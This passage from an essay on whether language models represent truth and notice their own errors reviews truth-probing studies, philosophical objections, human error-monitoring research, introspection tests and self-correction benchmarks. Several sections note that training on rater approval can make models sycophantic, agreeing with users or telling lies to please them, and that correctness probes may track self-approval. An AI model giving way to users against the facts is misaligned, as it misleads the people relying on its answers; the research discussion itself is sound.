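| Counting among two cities | Counting among five cities | 0.57 |
| Counting among five cities | Counting among five cities | 0.82 |
| Sums with two operations | Sums with three operations | Below 0.65 |

The first result is some of the best evidence for a general signal, since "37 + 15 = 52" and "Paris is in France" have little in common except that both are correct. The counting results show how limited the signal is. A probe trained on five-city statements works fairly well on them, so the hidden states contain information about their truth, but that information doesn't lie along the direction for two-city statements. Two-city statements may require no counting, because the model can check each city separately.

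Poulis and colleagues did not test whether the models could answer these questions. If a model can't keep count of the German cities in a list, it has no correct answer for a probe to find. Some of the probes may therefore have failed because the model couldn't work out the answer, not because it represents truth differently in each subject. The harder statements were also longer, which could have affected the probes.

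Lack of knowledge causes a similar problem with ordinary facts. The statement "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that has never encountered Bissau may have no basis for representing it as false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) tested 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. It also included statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which a model could not have learned to be true or false.

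Standard probes often confidently classified these statements as true or false. They also transferred poorly between the three subjects, and in some settings did worse than asking the model directly, although the models were biased towards one answer. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad designed a probe with a separate direction for each of three classes: true, false and neither. It finds the informative tokens rather than assuming that the full stop is the one to use, since "The city of Riga is in" is neither true nor false until the country appears. This probe did better both on the subject it was trained on and on the others. Its directions for "true" and "false" were not opposites, as they would be if truth and falsehood were two ends of a single scale.

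These results come from short English sentences relating two things, but they suggest that many earlier probes classified statements as true or false even when the model had no information about them. Such a probe measures something other than what the model takes to be true.

### One direction or many

In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) examined how much of the truth signal lies along a single direction in 14 models with up to about 3 billion parameters. He used pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", found the direction along which the hidden states within each pair differed most, and compared it with an ordinary linear probe. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the single direction had an AUC of 0.94 on 45 pairs about familiar facts, close to the probe's 0.99. On 250 pairs from a harder set, the direction scored 0.79 and the probe 0.85. When he combined that set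 with TruthfulQA, the direction's AUC fell to 0.64, while the probe's was 0.84.

Vicidomini suggests that the model represents truth along one dimension for facts it knows and more diffusely for facts it doesn't. But an ordinary linear probe also uses just one direction, so the gap shows only that the largest difference between true and false statements is not always the most useful one for telling them apart. This is a weaker conclusion than the claim that truth requires several dimensions. He also reports that the gap narrows within each model family as models know more, but his figures do not consistently support this. In both the Granite and the Gemma pairs, the model that completed more facts correctly had the larger gap.

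His results on negation are clearer. A direction fitted to ordinary statements had an AUC of 0.98 on such statements but 0.08 on negated ones. A direction that averaged the two kinds had an AUC of 0.95 on the negated statements. The reversal in the two-dimensional example therefore also occurs in a real model, but another direction in the same hidden states avoids it.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that models have some directions that separate true from false across many domains and others that work only within one, which would explain why probes succeed in some cases and fail in others. The similarity between two domains' directions very closely predicted how well a probe trained on one transferred to the other. The paper also reports that post-training reorganises the directions considerably and moves lies told to please a user further from other kinds of falsehood.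 A probe trained on statements about capital cities may therefore miss these lies.

### Changing the context

Even for a single set of statements, the truth direction can depend on the surrounding words. Poulis and colleagues compared statements on their own with the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts about cities, the truth directions with and without the question were almost at right angles in many layers, so a statement's position along one did little to predict its position along the other. However, probes trained on sums transferred to facts about cities even better with the question than without it.

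In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) studied how relevant background information, such as a fact-check or a film synopsis, affects a model's internal representation of truth. They told four assistant models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, to write for or against a statement, with and without the background. For each statement, they subtracted the hidden state just before a false continuation from the one just before a true continuation. The angle between the directions with and without background was close to 90 degrees in the early layers and fell sharply in the middle layers, but never reached zero. Background that contradicted what a model had learned in training changed the direction more than background that agreed with it.

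This is limited evidence about belief because the models were following instructions to support or oppose a statement. The direction may partly reflect the stance they were about to take, which can differ from belief, as when a debater argues for a claim they think is false.

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that information a model represents as factual at the start of a long conversation may be represented as non-factual by the end, and vice versa. These changes mainly affect information related to the conversation's topic, while representations of unrelated general facts usually stay the same. Altering the hidden state along the same direction can also have very different effects at different points in the conversation.

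People do something similar when they follow a story. A reader of Sherlock Holmes treats "Holmes lives in Baker Street" as correct and "Holmes lives in Leeds" as incorrect without believing that Holmes exists. After she puts the book down, it is easy to show that she still doesn't believe he exists. But if a model's ordinary factual signal reverses during a conversation, a probe trained on isolated sentences can't show whether the model's beliefs have changed or only what it treats as correct for that conversation.

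### Truth, plausibility or opinion

A direction in a model's activations that separates true sentences from false ones might instead track how plausible a sentence is, how many people believe it, or what the current speaker would say. Testing "Paris is in France" can't distinguish these possibilities, because the sentence is true, plausible, widely believed and something almost any speaker would say. Researchers need statements for which these properties differ.

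Plausibility is the easiest alternative explanation to test. "Paris is not in Australia" is true, but it is an odd sentence to write, and its place names don't usually appear together. The middle-layer probes of Poulis and colleagues classify such sentences correctly. They also transfer from sums to cities, which would be hard to explain if the signal only reflected which words commonly occur together. Early-layer directions, however, may well reflect little more than that.

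It is harder to rule out that a probe detects common opinion rather than truth. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that researchers must train probes on settled facts, which also tend to be easy to check online, accepted by scientists and believed by most Westerners. A probe could have learned any of these properties. One could test this by applying the probe to widely repeated falsehoods, such as the claim that people use only 10 per cent of their brains, but a low score would be ambiguous. Internet training data also contains many corrections of the myth, so the score might reflect what informed people say.

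The conversation results suggest that, for matters under discussion, models represent what the speaker, or at least the current context, treats as true. The experiments with implanted facts also suggest this, since ordinary truth probes classified a falsehood as true even when researchers had only put it in the prompt. But the way models represent general facts mostly stays the same when the subject changes. A reasonable reading is that models combine stored information about the world with information about what the current text assumes, and that many probes detect both. The balance between the two probably varies with the layer and the prompt, and no one has measured it well enough to say that a given direction represents truth itself.

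### When a truth direction would count as a belief

An experimenter can find out whether someone thinks P is more likely than Q by offering them a choice between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that this doesn't work with a language model, which can't receive the dollar and may have no use for it. They recommend examining the model's hidden states, and propose that a representation is belief-like to the extent that it meets four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

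Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. The number of stars in the galaxy would be an unfair test. Similarly, someone learning a foreign language from its speakers would start by asking about the chairs in the room rather than monetary policy. The evidence for accuracy is good on familiar facts, with AUCs above 0.9 even in small models, but much weaker on obscure facts and statements that require counting. This unevenness is not strong evidence against the model having beliefs, since people are also more often right about familiar things.

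Coherence requires the representation to respect logical relations. If a model represents "Paris is in France" as true, it should not also represent "Paris is not in France" as true, and it should treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" the same as "the dog is to the left of the cup". The early probes failed this test badly. Later ones handle negation and pairs of statements joined by "and" in the middle layers, so coherence has improved in simple cases. A separate signal for "neither", Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's third class, isn't necessarily incoherent. Somebody who has never heard of Staakess can give both the claim about it and its negation a probability of one half, and those probabilities still add up to 1.

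Herrmann and Levinstein also include uniformity as a criterion, meaning that researchers should be able to read a model's beliefs about numbers, cities and people in the same way. Their reasons are partly practical, since a probe is of little use if it works only on subjects where people already know the answers. The evidence is weakest on this criterion. Some directions transfer from sums to cities, but others fail to transfer from two cities to five. A model might track truth by different means in different subjects, in which case Herrmann and Levinstein would say that it has beliefs in some sense but no single belief-like representation. Better methods could also reveal a pattern that simple probes miss.

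The last criterion, use, requires that the representation help determine what the model does. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If someone shifted its hidden state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, and the model used that state as a belief, it might recommend a newspaper instead.

In practice, interventions usually test something simpler. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad took unfinished sentences such as "The city of Riga is in" and shifted the hidden state of the last token along a truth direction or against it. They compared the change in the probability of the right country with the change for a random word. At the strongest setting, the extra effect on the right answer was 0.44 standard deviations for their probe's direction and 0.16 for the simple difference between averages. Adarsh and colleagues report that shifts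 along their directions reliably flipped the models' outputs. So models use at least some of the information that these probes find.

The directions that best meet one criterion may not best meet another. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that directions specific to one domain change outputs more effectively than general ones. Its explanation is that a general direction may be only a mixture of specific ones, useful for monitoring the model but not a cause of what the model does. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad think their directions are both transferable and causally effective, but they tested them on three similar kinds of statement. So far, there is fair evidence that models have belief-like representations within particular subjects, but not much evidence for a single representation that plays the same role across all subjects.

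### Mácha's objection

The philosopher Jakub Mácha thinks probes cannot show that models represent truth. In *Language Without Propositions* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, he argues that only propositions are true or false, so a system must represent propositions in order to represent truth. Current models represent the meanings of tokens and have no dedicated place to store a proposition with its truth value. They recombine words that tend to go together and output plausible falsehoods that appear nowhere in the training text.

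This is also an argument for premise 2. Frankfurt's bluffing student understands the standard he ignores, but Mácha writes that a language model "has no concept of truth and therefore no capacity to disregard it." Training the model only on true sentences wouldn't help, because it would still combine their parts into false ones.

Mácha's best evidence comes from attempts to correct individual facts. In one experiment, researchers altered a model so that it named Windhoek instead of "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia. The change also made the model less likely to name Moscow as the capital of Russia, which suggests that it does not store each fact separately. Mácha would like future models to give each basic proposition its own vector, in the spirit of the logical atomism that Bertrand Russell and Ludwig Wittgenstein developed in the early twentieth century.

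The strongest reply is that a representation can be spread across a network and still be a representation. Mácha accepts that current models encode basic propositions in this distributed form, but he objects that the encodings overlap, so that changing one disturbs others. This overlap makes a model hard to edit and may well cause errors, but it does not follow that the model represents no propositions. Human memories presumably aren't stored separately either, and a brain surgeon who tried to change a single belief would probably disturb others.

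Probing results support the reply. In Vicidomini's pairs, the last token is the same full stop in both sentences, yet the direction still separates the true sentence from the false one. The network has therefore combined information from the earlier words in a way that depends on what the whole sentence claims. To classify "Paris is not in Australia" correctly, it must combine the city, the country and the word "not". A system that represented only the separate meanings of words would not be expected to group this sentence with "Paris is in France" rather than with "Paris is in Australia".

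Mácha also argues that models output too many falsehoods for anyone to interpret them as having beliefs. Davidson thought that an interpreter must assume a speaker is mostly right, and Mácha thinks hallucinations rule out this assumption. David Chalmers, whose view Mácha criticises, replies that people also get many things wrong and that models answer many kinds of question consistently well. Herrmann and Levinstein's remark about the foreign speaker strengthens this reply, because an interpreter needs agreement on obvious matters, and most models do well on those. Mácha's case is more persuasive for obscure facts and for tasks that require keeping track of several intermediate results, where truth directions also fail.

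### From tracking truth to having the concept

If researchers found a direction that met all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria, it would be good evidence that the model has beliefs, or states that function much like beliefs. It would not show that the model has the concept of truth. Similarly, scientists might one day train a probe on scans of a dog's brain to detect whether the dog expects a ball in the grass. Even if the probe were accurate and the state it detected explained where the dog runs, that would not show that the dog thinks about truth.

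A model's hidden state for "Paris is in France" may just be its belief that Paris is in France, which is a belief about a city. To think that the sentence is true, the model would have to think about the sentence, and to think that someone who denies it is mistaken, it would have to think about that person's belief. Researchers chose the label "true" for the probe's output, and the model need not have a corresponding concept.

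To have the thin concept, a model must also connect such states with the word "true", so that it accepts "'p' is true" whenever it accepts p. Marks and Tegmark came close to testing this when they shifted hidden states while a model was judging whether a statement was true or false. But the statement was in the prompt, and the model may have used "true" only as a way of saying yes. A more demanding experiment could use Ann's card. Researchers would shift the hidden state for "The key is under the mat" towards falsehood, then ask the model where the key is and whether everything Ann wrote is true. If both answers changed, the same information would govern what the model says about the key and how it uses "true" for a claim it has to identify indirectly.

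The normative concept requires more than a score for each statement. To treat Maria as mistaken about the museum, a model has to represent both that the museum is closed and that Maria thinks it is open. Capable models answer false-belief questions correctly, so they presumably keep both pieces of information somewhere. The probing studies do not show whether a truth direction helps models compare the two or only tracks whichever view the conversation currently favours.

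## Whether models detect and correct their own errors

Researchers find truth directions mostly with statements they wrote themselves. A model could classify those statements well and still never notice errors in its own answers, which are the subject of the popular argument. Suppose a bookkeeper adds up a column of figures and writes 412 instead of 421. Any of four things can then happen without the others: an auditor notes the error in a file the bookkeeper never sees, the bookkeeper vaguely senses that the total is off, she adds up the column again and changes the figure, or she thinks, "I got that wrong."

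During training, a program outside the network computes the loss by comparing the model's predictions with the tokens that actually came next. When someone later asks the trained model a question, the program has no right answer to compare with the model's output, so it can't compute a loss. Surprisal measures how unlikely a word is, not whether it is false, so it can't substitute for the loss.

A model might still have an error signal in its hidden states, something like the bookkeeper's vague sense, and might use it to stop, hedge or revise. This wouldn't show that the model can judge that it was wrong, because people often detect and correct errors without judging that they have made any.

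### Errors that people correct without noticing

People's eyes tend to jump towards a light that suddenly appears to one side, but in the antisaccade task they have to look the opposite way. Participants in *Error Awareness and Salience Processing in the Oddball Task* looked the wrong way on 27.5 per cent of trials and noticed only about half of these errors. Their eyes moved straight to the correct side after 93 per cent of the unnoticed errors, but after only 64 per cent of the noticed ones. Only 14 people took part, and a quick correction may itself make an error easier to miss. But participants didn't need to notice an error to correct it.

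In *Error-related brain potentials are differentially related to awareness of response errors*, Nieuwenhuis, Ridderinkhof and colleagues (2001) recorded electrical activity in the brain during this task. After each trial, participants pressed a button if they thought they had looked the wrong way. Within about a tenth of a second of an error, electrodes on the scalp typically pick up a sharp negative voltage called the error-related negativity. This signal appeared after participants' errors whether or not they noticed them. A later, slower positive wave was much larger after errors they noticed. People usually respond more slowly on the trial after an error, but these participants did so only when they had noticed it. The researchers concluded that the brain has two processes for monitoring errors, and that only the later one goes with consciously recognising them.

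The early response may be partly linked to awareness. Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025) report in *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity* that some studies have found a larger early response to errors that people report, while others have found no difference. In their own experiment, people were aware of errors without showing the early response. Participants had to press a key for the middle letter in a row and ignore the letters around it, which always belonged to a different key. On a third of the trials the middle letter was missing, so someone who pressed the key for the surrounding letters could work out that this was wrong without knowing which key was right. Most participants could report such errors, and the later wave appeared without the early one.

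People can have an error signal, and even act on it, without thinking that they have made an error. Finding such a signal in a language model therefore does not by itself show that the model has the concept of a mistake.

### A second evaluation after the answer

It is not obvious how a model could detect its own errors. When a program always picks the token to which the model gives the highest probability, every token in the answer is the one the model rated most probable at that step. If that probability were the model's only measure of confidence, it would have no basis for rejecting the answer. People can reject their own answers because recognising an answer differs from recalling it. Someone trying to remember who wrote a novel may say a name and realise on hearing it that it is wrong, even if they can't think of a better one.

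Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, tested whether models also evaluate an answer after completing it. They asked Gemma 3 27B, an open assistant model from Google, 7,227 trivia questions and had it state its confidence in each answer. They then showed it its answer, asked whether it was correct, and asked for a second attempt. The model got 75.5 per cent right the first time. It approved 98 per cent of its right answers, but also 68 per cent of its wrong ones. By these figures, the model rarely rejected its answers, but about five out of six of those it rejected were wrong.

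A model's confidence is well calibrated if, for example, 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are right. Gemma's stated confidence was off by 13 percentage points on average, and the probabilities of its answer tokens were off by 20. Both were moderately good at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of about 0.75. Stated confidence also predicted which of its wrong answers Gemma would later reject, with an AUC of 0.74, while the token probabilities did no better than chance. A probe on the hidden state at the line break immediately after the answer predicted these rejections better, with an AUC of 0.96. Information in these networks passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the model had computed this state before it processed the question about whether the answer was correct.

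The researchers tested whether the model uses this information by replacing its internal representation of the answer with averages. The model could then no longer distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Restoring only the original hidden state at the line break brought back about three-quarters of this ability. Removing only that state had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carries the same information. Kumaran and other colleagues had earlier found that the state at the line break also influences the confidence that a model reports. This counts against the claim by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc that no internal confidence signal lies behind a model's "I'm not sure".

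The signal also contained a little information about which errors the model could fix. When Gemma changed a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time. Nothing in Gemma's outputs predicted which changes would succeed. The probe predicted this only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.61, though it reached 0.77 for a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B.

When the researchers substituted wrong answers that the model had not produced, the model was better at detecting them and less inclined to approve. The second evaluation therefore seems to be a general check of whether an answer fits a question, rather than a way for the model to monitor its own behavior. Such a check can still help the model find its own errors, just as a person uses the same skills to proofread her own letter as someone else's.

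### What the signal follows

An error signal might vary with something that usually accompanies error, such as unfamiliarity. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two unfinished sentences. The first is "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of". A model that has learned nothing about such a person has nothing to recall, and may output "Portland". The second is the same sentence about Barack Obama. Here the model may output "Chicago" instead of Honolulu, because it recalls his strong association with the city where he lived and worked.

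One study collected Llama 3 8B's answers to 12,293 factual questions, of which 3,506 were right. It sorted the wrong answers by blocking the flow of information from the person's name to the rest of the sentence and measuring how much the model's prediction changed. The change was small for 7,381 errors, so the name had contributed little to them. It was large for the other 1,406, as it typically was for right answers. Existing methods of detecting errors from internal signals separated the first group from right answers well, with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.93. The AUCs were between 0.48 and 0.69 for the second group, whose errors came from a strong association.

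Familiarity explains much of this difference. For the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 94 per cent of answers were errors to which the subject's name had contributed little. The names' hidden states were slightly weaker in such errors than in right answers. When the researchers trained the model to decline questions it would get wrong, it learned to decline 82 per cent of those where the name had contributed little, but only 33 per cent of those where a strong association had misled it. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, rather than whether the result is true.

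*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) raises the separate concern that a probe trained to detect correctness may instead have learned to detect the model's approval of its own answers. This could happen because a model usually approves of its right answers more than its wrong ones. Approval doesn't match correctness when a model wrongly answers that 14 × 14 is 197 and then confirms it, or gives the right answer and then rejects it. Lu collected such cases from four assistant models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using mathematics problems and questions about film actors.

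Lu trained one kind of probe on one of the two subjects, using only whether answers were right, and tested it on the conflict cases from the other subject. In all eight tests, the probe tended to score wrong answers that the model approved above right answers that the model rejected. The AUCs for this reversed ranking ranged from 0.57 to 0.87. Lu selected cases in which the model's verdict was clear and at odds with the facts, so the results don't show how often this happens. The signal might reflect the model's commitment to an answer rather than an assessment of it.

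This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a probe to detect lies or hallucinations, but it is less damaging to the idea that models have something like doubt. People's doubts also depend on what they believe, and no internal signal can track facts that the system has no information about. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues describe an experiment from 2000 in which Scheffers and Coles made letters hard to see. The early brain response was large after right answers that participants felt sure were wrong, and small after wrong answers they felt sure were right. A different study found that the response occurred after slips, in which someone knows what to do but does something else, and not after cases where the person failed to remember what to do. Much like the signal in Llama, the human error signal can therefore miss errors caused by wrong information.

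### Introspection

Even if a model's hidden states contain information about whether its answer is correct, the model may not be able to detect and report that information. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the evidence so far doesn't establish this ability. They set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. First, the report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone, which they call privileged access. Second, the report must come from a representation *of* those states, not just from a process that the states influence.

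Some earlier experiments fail the first condition. In one test of whether a model can monitor its own hidden states, researchers used those states to sort sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" into two groups. They gave the model examples from each group and asked it to classify new sentences. The model did well, but it may not have needed to monitor its states, because the groups largely reflected whether the sentence described something unethical, which anyone can judge by reading it. When Singh and colleagues based the groups on an arbitrary pattern in the hidden states, accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the larger group.

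In another experiment, researchers at Anthropic added the pattern for a concept to the hidden states of its Claude models, which could then report with some accuracy that something had altered them. This meets the first condition, since the change was not in the input. But altered states are also unusual, and the models may have detected only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which they used the wording of the prompt to push the model towards a concept and left its hidden states unaltered. Four open models often reported that their states had been altered in these trials too, even when told to distinguish the two cases. Singh and colleagues could not test the original Claude model, which is not available outside Anthropic.

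Even accurate reports would not satisfy the second condition. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some quantity in the network passes a threshold. The rule could be reliable without representing the network's states as anything. The same applies to the signal at the line break. Kumaran and colleagues call it "second-order" because it is partly independent of the process that produced the answer, but it could have that independence without being about the process.

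These criticisms leave open whether models have the concept of a mistake, because people rarely discover their mistakes by looking inward. Maria learned that she was wrong about the museum when she found its doors locked. To judge that she was wrong, she only had to remember what she had told her friend and compare it with the facts. A model's earlier words are still in the conversation, so it could make the same comparison without privileged access to its hidden states. It would be judging its own claim as it might judge anyone else's, which is also how people judge things they have forgotten writing.

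### Raising an error without being asked

The forum contributor predicted that a model will carry on with an error until a user raises the possibility of a mistake. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests something close to this by planting the same error in either the user's message or the model's own reply. In a very simple example, the user asks what 1 + 1 is. When the user's message adds that the answer is 3, the model politely explains that it is 2. When the planted words "The answer is 3" instead begin the model's reply, the model ends its turn without correcting them.

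The error is identical whether it appears in the user's message or the model's own reply, so a model that corrects the user has the knowledge to correct itself. To calculate the "blind spot", Tsui divides the rate at which a model corrects errors in its own reply by the rate at which it corrects them in the user's message, then subtracts the result from 1. If a model corrects 80 of 100 errors in the user's message and 28 of them in its own reply, its blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65 per cent. The average over 14 open assistant models was 64.5 per cent. It was 52.5 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since replaced. Most companies don't let outsiders write the beginning of a model's reply, so comparable figures for closed models are scarce.

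Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent on average. Reasoning models had almost no blind spot, and some corrected errors in their own replies more often than errors in the user's message. The table shows the percentage of planted errors that the models recovered from to reach the right answer. The Qwen models can run with reasoning on or off. The other two rows each compare an assistant model with a reasoning model built from it.

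| Model | Without reasoning | Without reasoning, "Wait" added | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 56.7 | 90.2 | 90.8 |
| Phi-4 and Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 32.5 | 70.1 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7 | 86.8 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5 | 79.3 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 10.4 | 86.0 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 32.8 | 85.6 | 87.6 |

The contributor's first prediction therefore holds fairly well for many assistant models without reasoning, though even these models don't need to be told that they have made a mistake, since "Wait" doesn't mention one. The prediction is wrong for reasoning models, which often stop and revise without a user's involvement.

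Tsui attributes the difference to training examples. In several collections used to train assistant models, a typical example contains no words such as "wait" or "hold on" that signal a correction, because people who write example answers usually leave out their false starts. In two large collections of text produced by reasoning models, a typical example contains between 30 and 170 such words. Training Llama 3.1 8B on just 5,306 examples from one of these collections reduced its blind spot by 76 per cent. The model improved at correcting errors in arithmetic and mathematical reasoning even though more than 98 per cent of those examples had nothing to do with mathematics, so it had apparently learned a general habit of checking rather than more mathematics.

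Tsui counted a recovery only when the model reached the right answer, so writing "wait" must lead to some real checking. A defender of the popular argument can object that reasoning models have only learned to write the word as people do when they think aloud, but a verbal habit alone would not produce right answers. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that reasoning models have learned to act on the error signal at points where they provisionally settle on an answer, but did not test this. The models may instead simply work the problem out again and compare the results, without any earlier signal that something was wrong.

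The planted errors are a weakness of the experiment. A model that processes "The answer is 3" at the start of its reply did not produce those words, and may treat them as something to continue, like the play script in Shanahan's example. Tsui also tested errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When these errors appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them, and these are the ones they could have caught in their own answers. For the rest, the models may have lacked the necessary knowledge, or failed to use it both times. The 64.5 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate of how often models overlook errors in ordinary use.

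### Right answers and wrong ones under challenge

The contributor's second prediction was that a user can get a model to "correct" a right answer as easily as a wrong one. Kumaran and colleagues came close to a neutral test of this, because they asked whether the answer was correct without hinting either way. For Gemma and this question, the prediction was clearly wrong. Gemma changed about half of its wrong answers, and about a third of those changes were successful, so it corrected roughly 16 per cent of its errors. Its accuracy rose from 75.5 to 79.2 per cent, so it must have changed fewer than one in a hundred of its right answers to wrong ones.

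Other studies have found that asking models to reconsider makes them less accurate. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites research in which self-correction sometimes turned right answers into wrong ones, and a survey that found no convincing case of self-correction succeeding through prompting alone, except on tasks unusually well suited to it. It proposes having the model review its work in a new session, where the text no longer appears as its own output. Results like these seem to support the contributor, but accuracy can fall even when a model is good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Whether accuracy falls depends partly on how accurate the model was to begin with.

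Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 answers right. Under challenge it drops 30 per cent of the right answers, which is 21, and repairs 60 per cent of the 30 wrong ones, which is 18. It now has 70 − 21 + 18 = 67 right answers. The challenge has made it less accurate even though it changed wrong answers for the better twice as often as it dropped right ones. In general, accuracy rises only if

repair rate ÷ drop rate > right answers ÷ wrong answers

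In this example the left side is 2 and the right side is 2.33. A model that starts with 90 per cent of its answers right would gain from reconsidering only if it were more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one.

A flat "No, that's wrong" differs from a neutral question because it tells the model what the user thinks. It offers no argument, unlike the invented documents and debates used to plant false facts, but it may still be evidence. Suppose a model's answer has a 70 per cent chance of being right, and users object to 80 per cent of wrong answers and 20 per cent of right ones. After an objection, the chance that the answer is right is

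(0.7 × 0.2) ÷ (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.37

So the model should become less confident in its answer. If users objected to right and wrong answers equally often, the chance that the answer was right would stay at 70 per cent, and the model should keep its answer. Giving way is a fault only when the objection doesn't justify it. A model that gave way as readily on 2 + 2 as on an obscure birthday would be failing to use its own information, and this would be better evidence for the contributor's view than any single case of giving way.

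Training can make that fault more likely. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, points out that what raters approve of is a fact about the world, and that a model trained on their ratings may track it accurately. If raters like agreement, the model learns to agree. On this account, a sycophantic model responds well enough to correction, but training has corrected it towards approval rather than the truth.

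### Checks from outside the model

A model that re-examines its own answer can use only the information it already has. If a strong association led it to answer "Chicago" the first time, the same association may lead it to judge that answer correct the second time.

Reynolds, a linguist and philosopher, distinguishes two ways in which an output can be answerable to the facts. The first is inherited. Human writing contains the results of many corrections by people who measured, looked things up and argued, and a model trained on it may preserve their effects. This depends on the text, since a model trained on propaganda inherits revisions that made the writing more persuasive, not more accurate. The second is live, and requires that a new discrepancy between the output and the facts can affect what the system produces now. Inherited answerability cannot supply this once training is over. If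 a museum changes its opening hours tomorrow, the change cannot affect the model's output through training that has already ended.

Reynolds's example of a live check is running code. A model writes a function, runs it, examines an error message or a failed test, and revises the function. A model that writes the function in one attempt may get it right, but if it doesn't, the failure has no way of reaching it. Reynolds uses the term "corrective control" for the ability to detect and repair new discrepancies, and lists five things it requires. Each has a counterpart in the coding example:

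- The facts must reach the system. What happens when the program runs depends on what the code really does.
- The system must be able to register a discrepancy, such as a failed test.
- The check must not simply repeat the original error. The computer runs the code as written, even if the model has misunderstood it.
- The discrepancy must be specific enough to guide a response, as when an error message names a line.
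- The system must be able to make a change that improves the output, and make it in time.

Detecting an error doesn't help unless the error is then corrected. Reynolds describes a thermometer with a separate monitor that correctly warns when the readings drift, but everyone ignores the warnings. Gemma was partly like this. The signal at the line break often came with a rejection of the first answer, but the model's second attempt was usually wrong too.

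Corrective control belongs to what Reynolds calls an arrangement, meaning the model together with the tools, records and reviewers that can affect its output. It is limited to what those tools, records and reviewers can check. A search tool can supply a museum's new hours only if its index is up to date. A calculator can catch an error in a sum, but not a number that was copied into it wrongly. A camera can help a model identify an object but doesn't measure its weight. Reynolds expects each tool to improve performance on some tasks and leave it unchanged on others, and has proposed experiments to test this but not yet run them on real systems.

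During training, a program can check a model's answers to mathematics problems, and the errors it finds change what the model outputs later. The model keeps the improvement after training ends, but the program no longer checks its answers. The model may be much better at arithmetic and still have no way to find out whether today's sales figure is right. A user's correction doesn't last beyond the conversation unless the system saves a note and loads it again.

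Tools count against premise 1 of the popular argument, but they do less to settle premise 2. An autopilot has at least some degree of everything on Reynolds's list, yet it compares a plane's heading with the set course and steers back without any idea of a mistake. A model that only edits the failing line of code may be doing no more than the eye does when it jumps back from the light. If the model also tells the user that its earlier assurance about the program was false, and looks for other code that relied on the same assumption, it is treating the assurance as a mistake.

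## How far people have and use these concepts

Many people would not go that far either. A programmer in a hurry, for example, fixes the failing line and forgets having promised that the program worked. Observations like this have long led people to answer the popular argument by saying that humans are no better than language models, because humans believe nonsense, pass on rumours and seldom wonder whether they are wrong.

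The retort could mean that some people lack the concept of a mistake, that they have it but don't think to apply it, or that they apply it and get the wrong answer, as when a juror weighs the testimony carefully but convicts an innocent man. Only the first would contradict premise 4, which says that people have the concepts of truth and error even while somebody is fooling them. Most of the usual evidence for the retort concerns adults who seem to have the concept but don't use it, or use it badly.

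### What people think truth is

Young children, and perhaps the older Nicaraguan signers, are the people most likely to lack the concept. Other adults differ mainly in their ideas about truth and knowledge.

In 2000 the psychologists Deanna Kuhn, Richard Cheney and Michael Weinstock set out a sequence of levels in how people think about knowledge. They told participants about two people who disagree, for instance about which of two pieces of music is better or what atoms are made of, and asked whether only one could be right and, if not, whether one view could still be better. An absolutist answers that only one can be right. A multiplist answers that both can be right and neither is better, since everyone is entitled to an opinion. An evaluativist accepts that both may have some merit but thinks evidence and argument can make one view better. Across seven groups of children, adolescents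 and adults, people tended to give up absolutism first about matters of taste and last about facts. Those who then became evaluativists tended to do so first about facts.

A multiplist about everything would resemble Price's Mo'ans, who see no fault in anyone who sincerely contradicts them. But someone can be a multiplist about music and still be sure there is a fact about whether the last train has left. The questions also measured opinions about disagreement, and a person with a poor theory of knowledge may still be good at noticing mistakes, just as people can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules.

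People also use the word "true" in different ways. On the correspondence theory of truth, a claim is true if it matches the facts, while on the coherence theory it is true if it fits with the other things one accepts. Kevin Reuter and Georg Brun reported in 2022 that ordinary speakers disagree about whether a claim is true when it meets only one of these conditions. Maria's claim about the museum would be such a case, because it fitted her evidence but the museum was closed. Reuter and Brun concluded that "true" is ambiguous between the two meanings.

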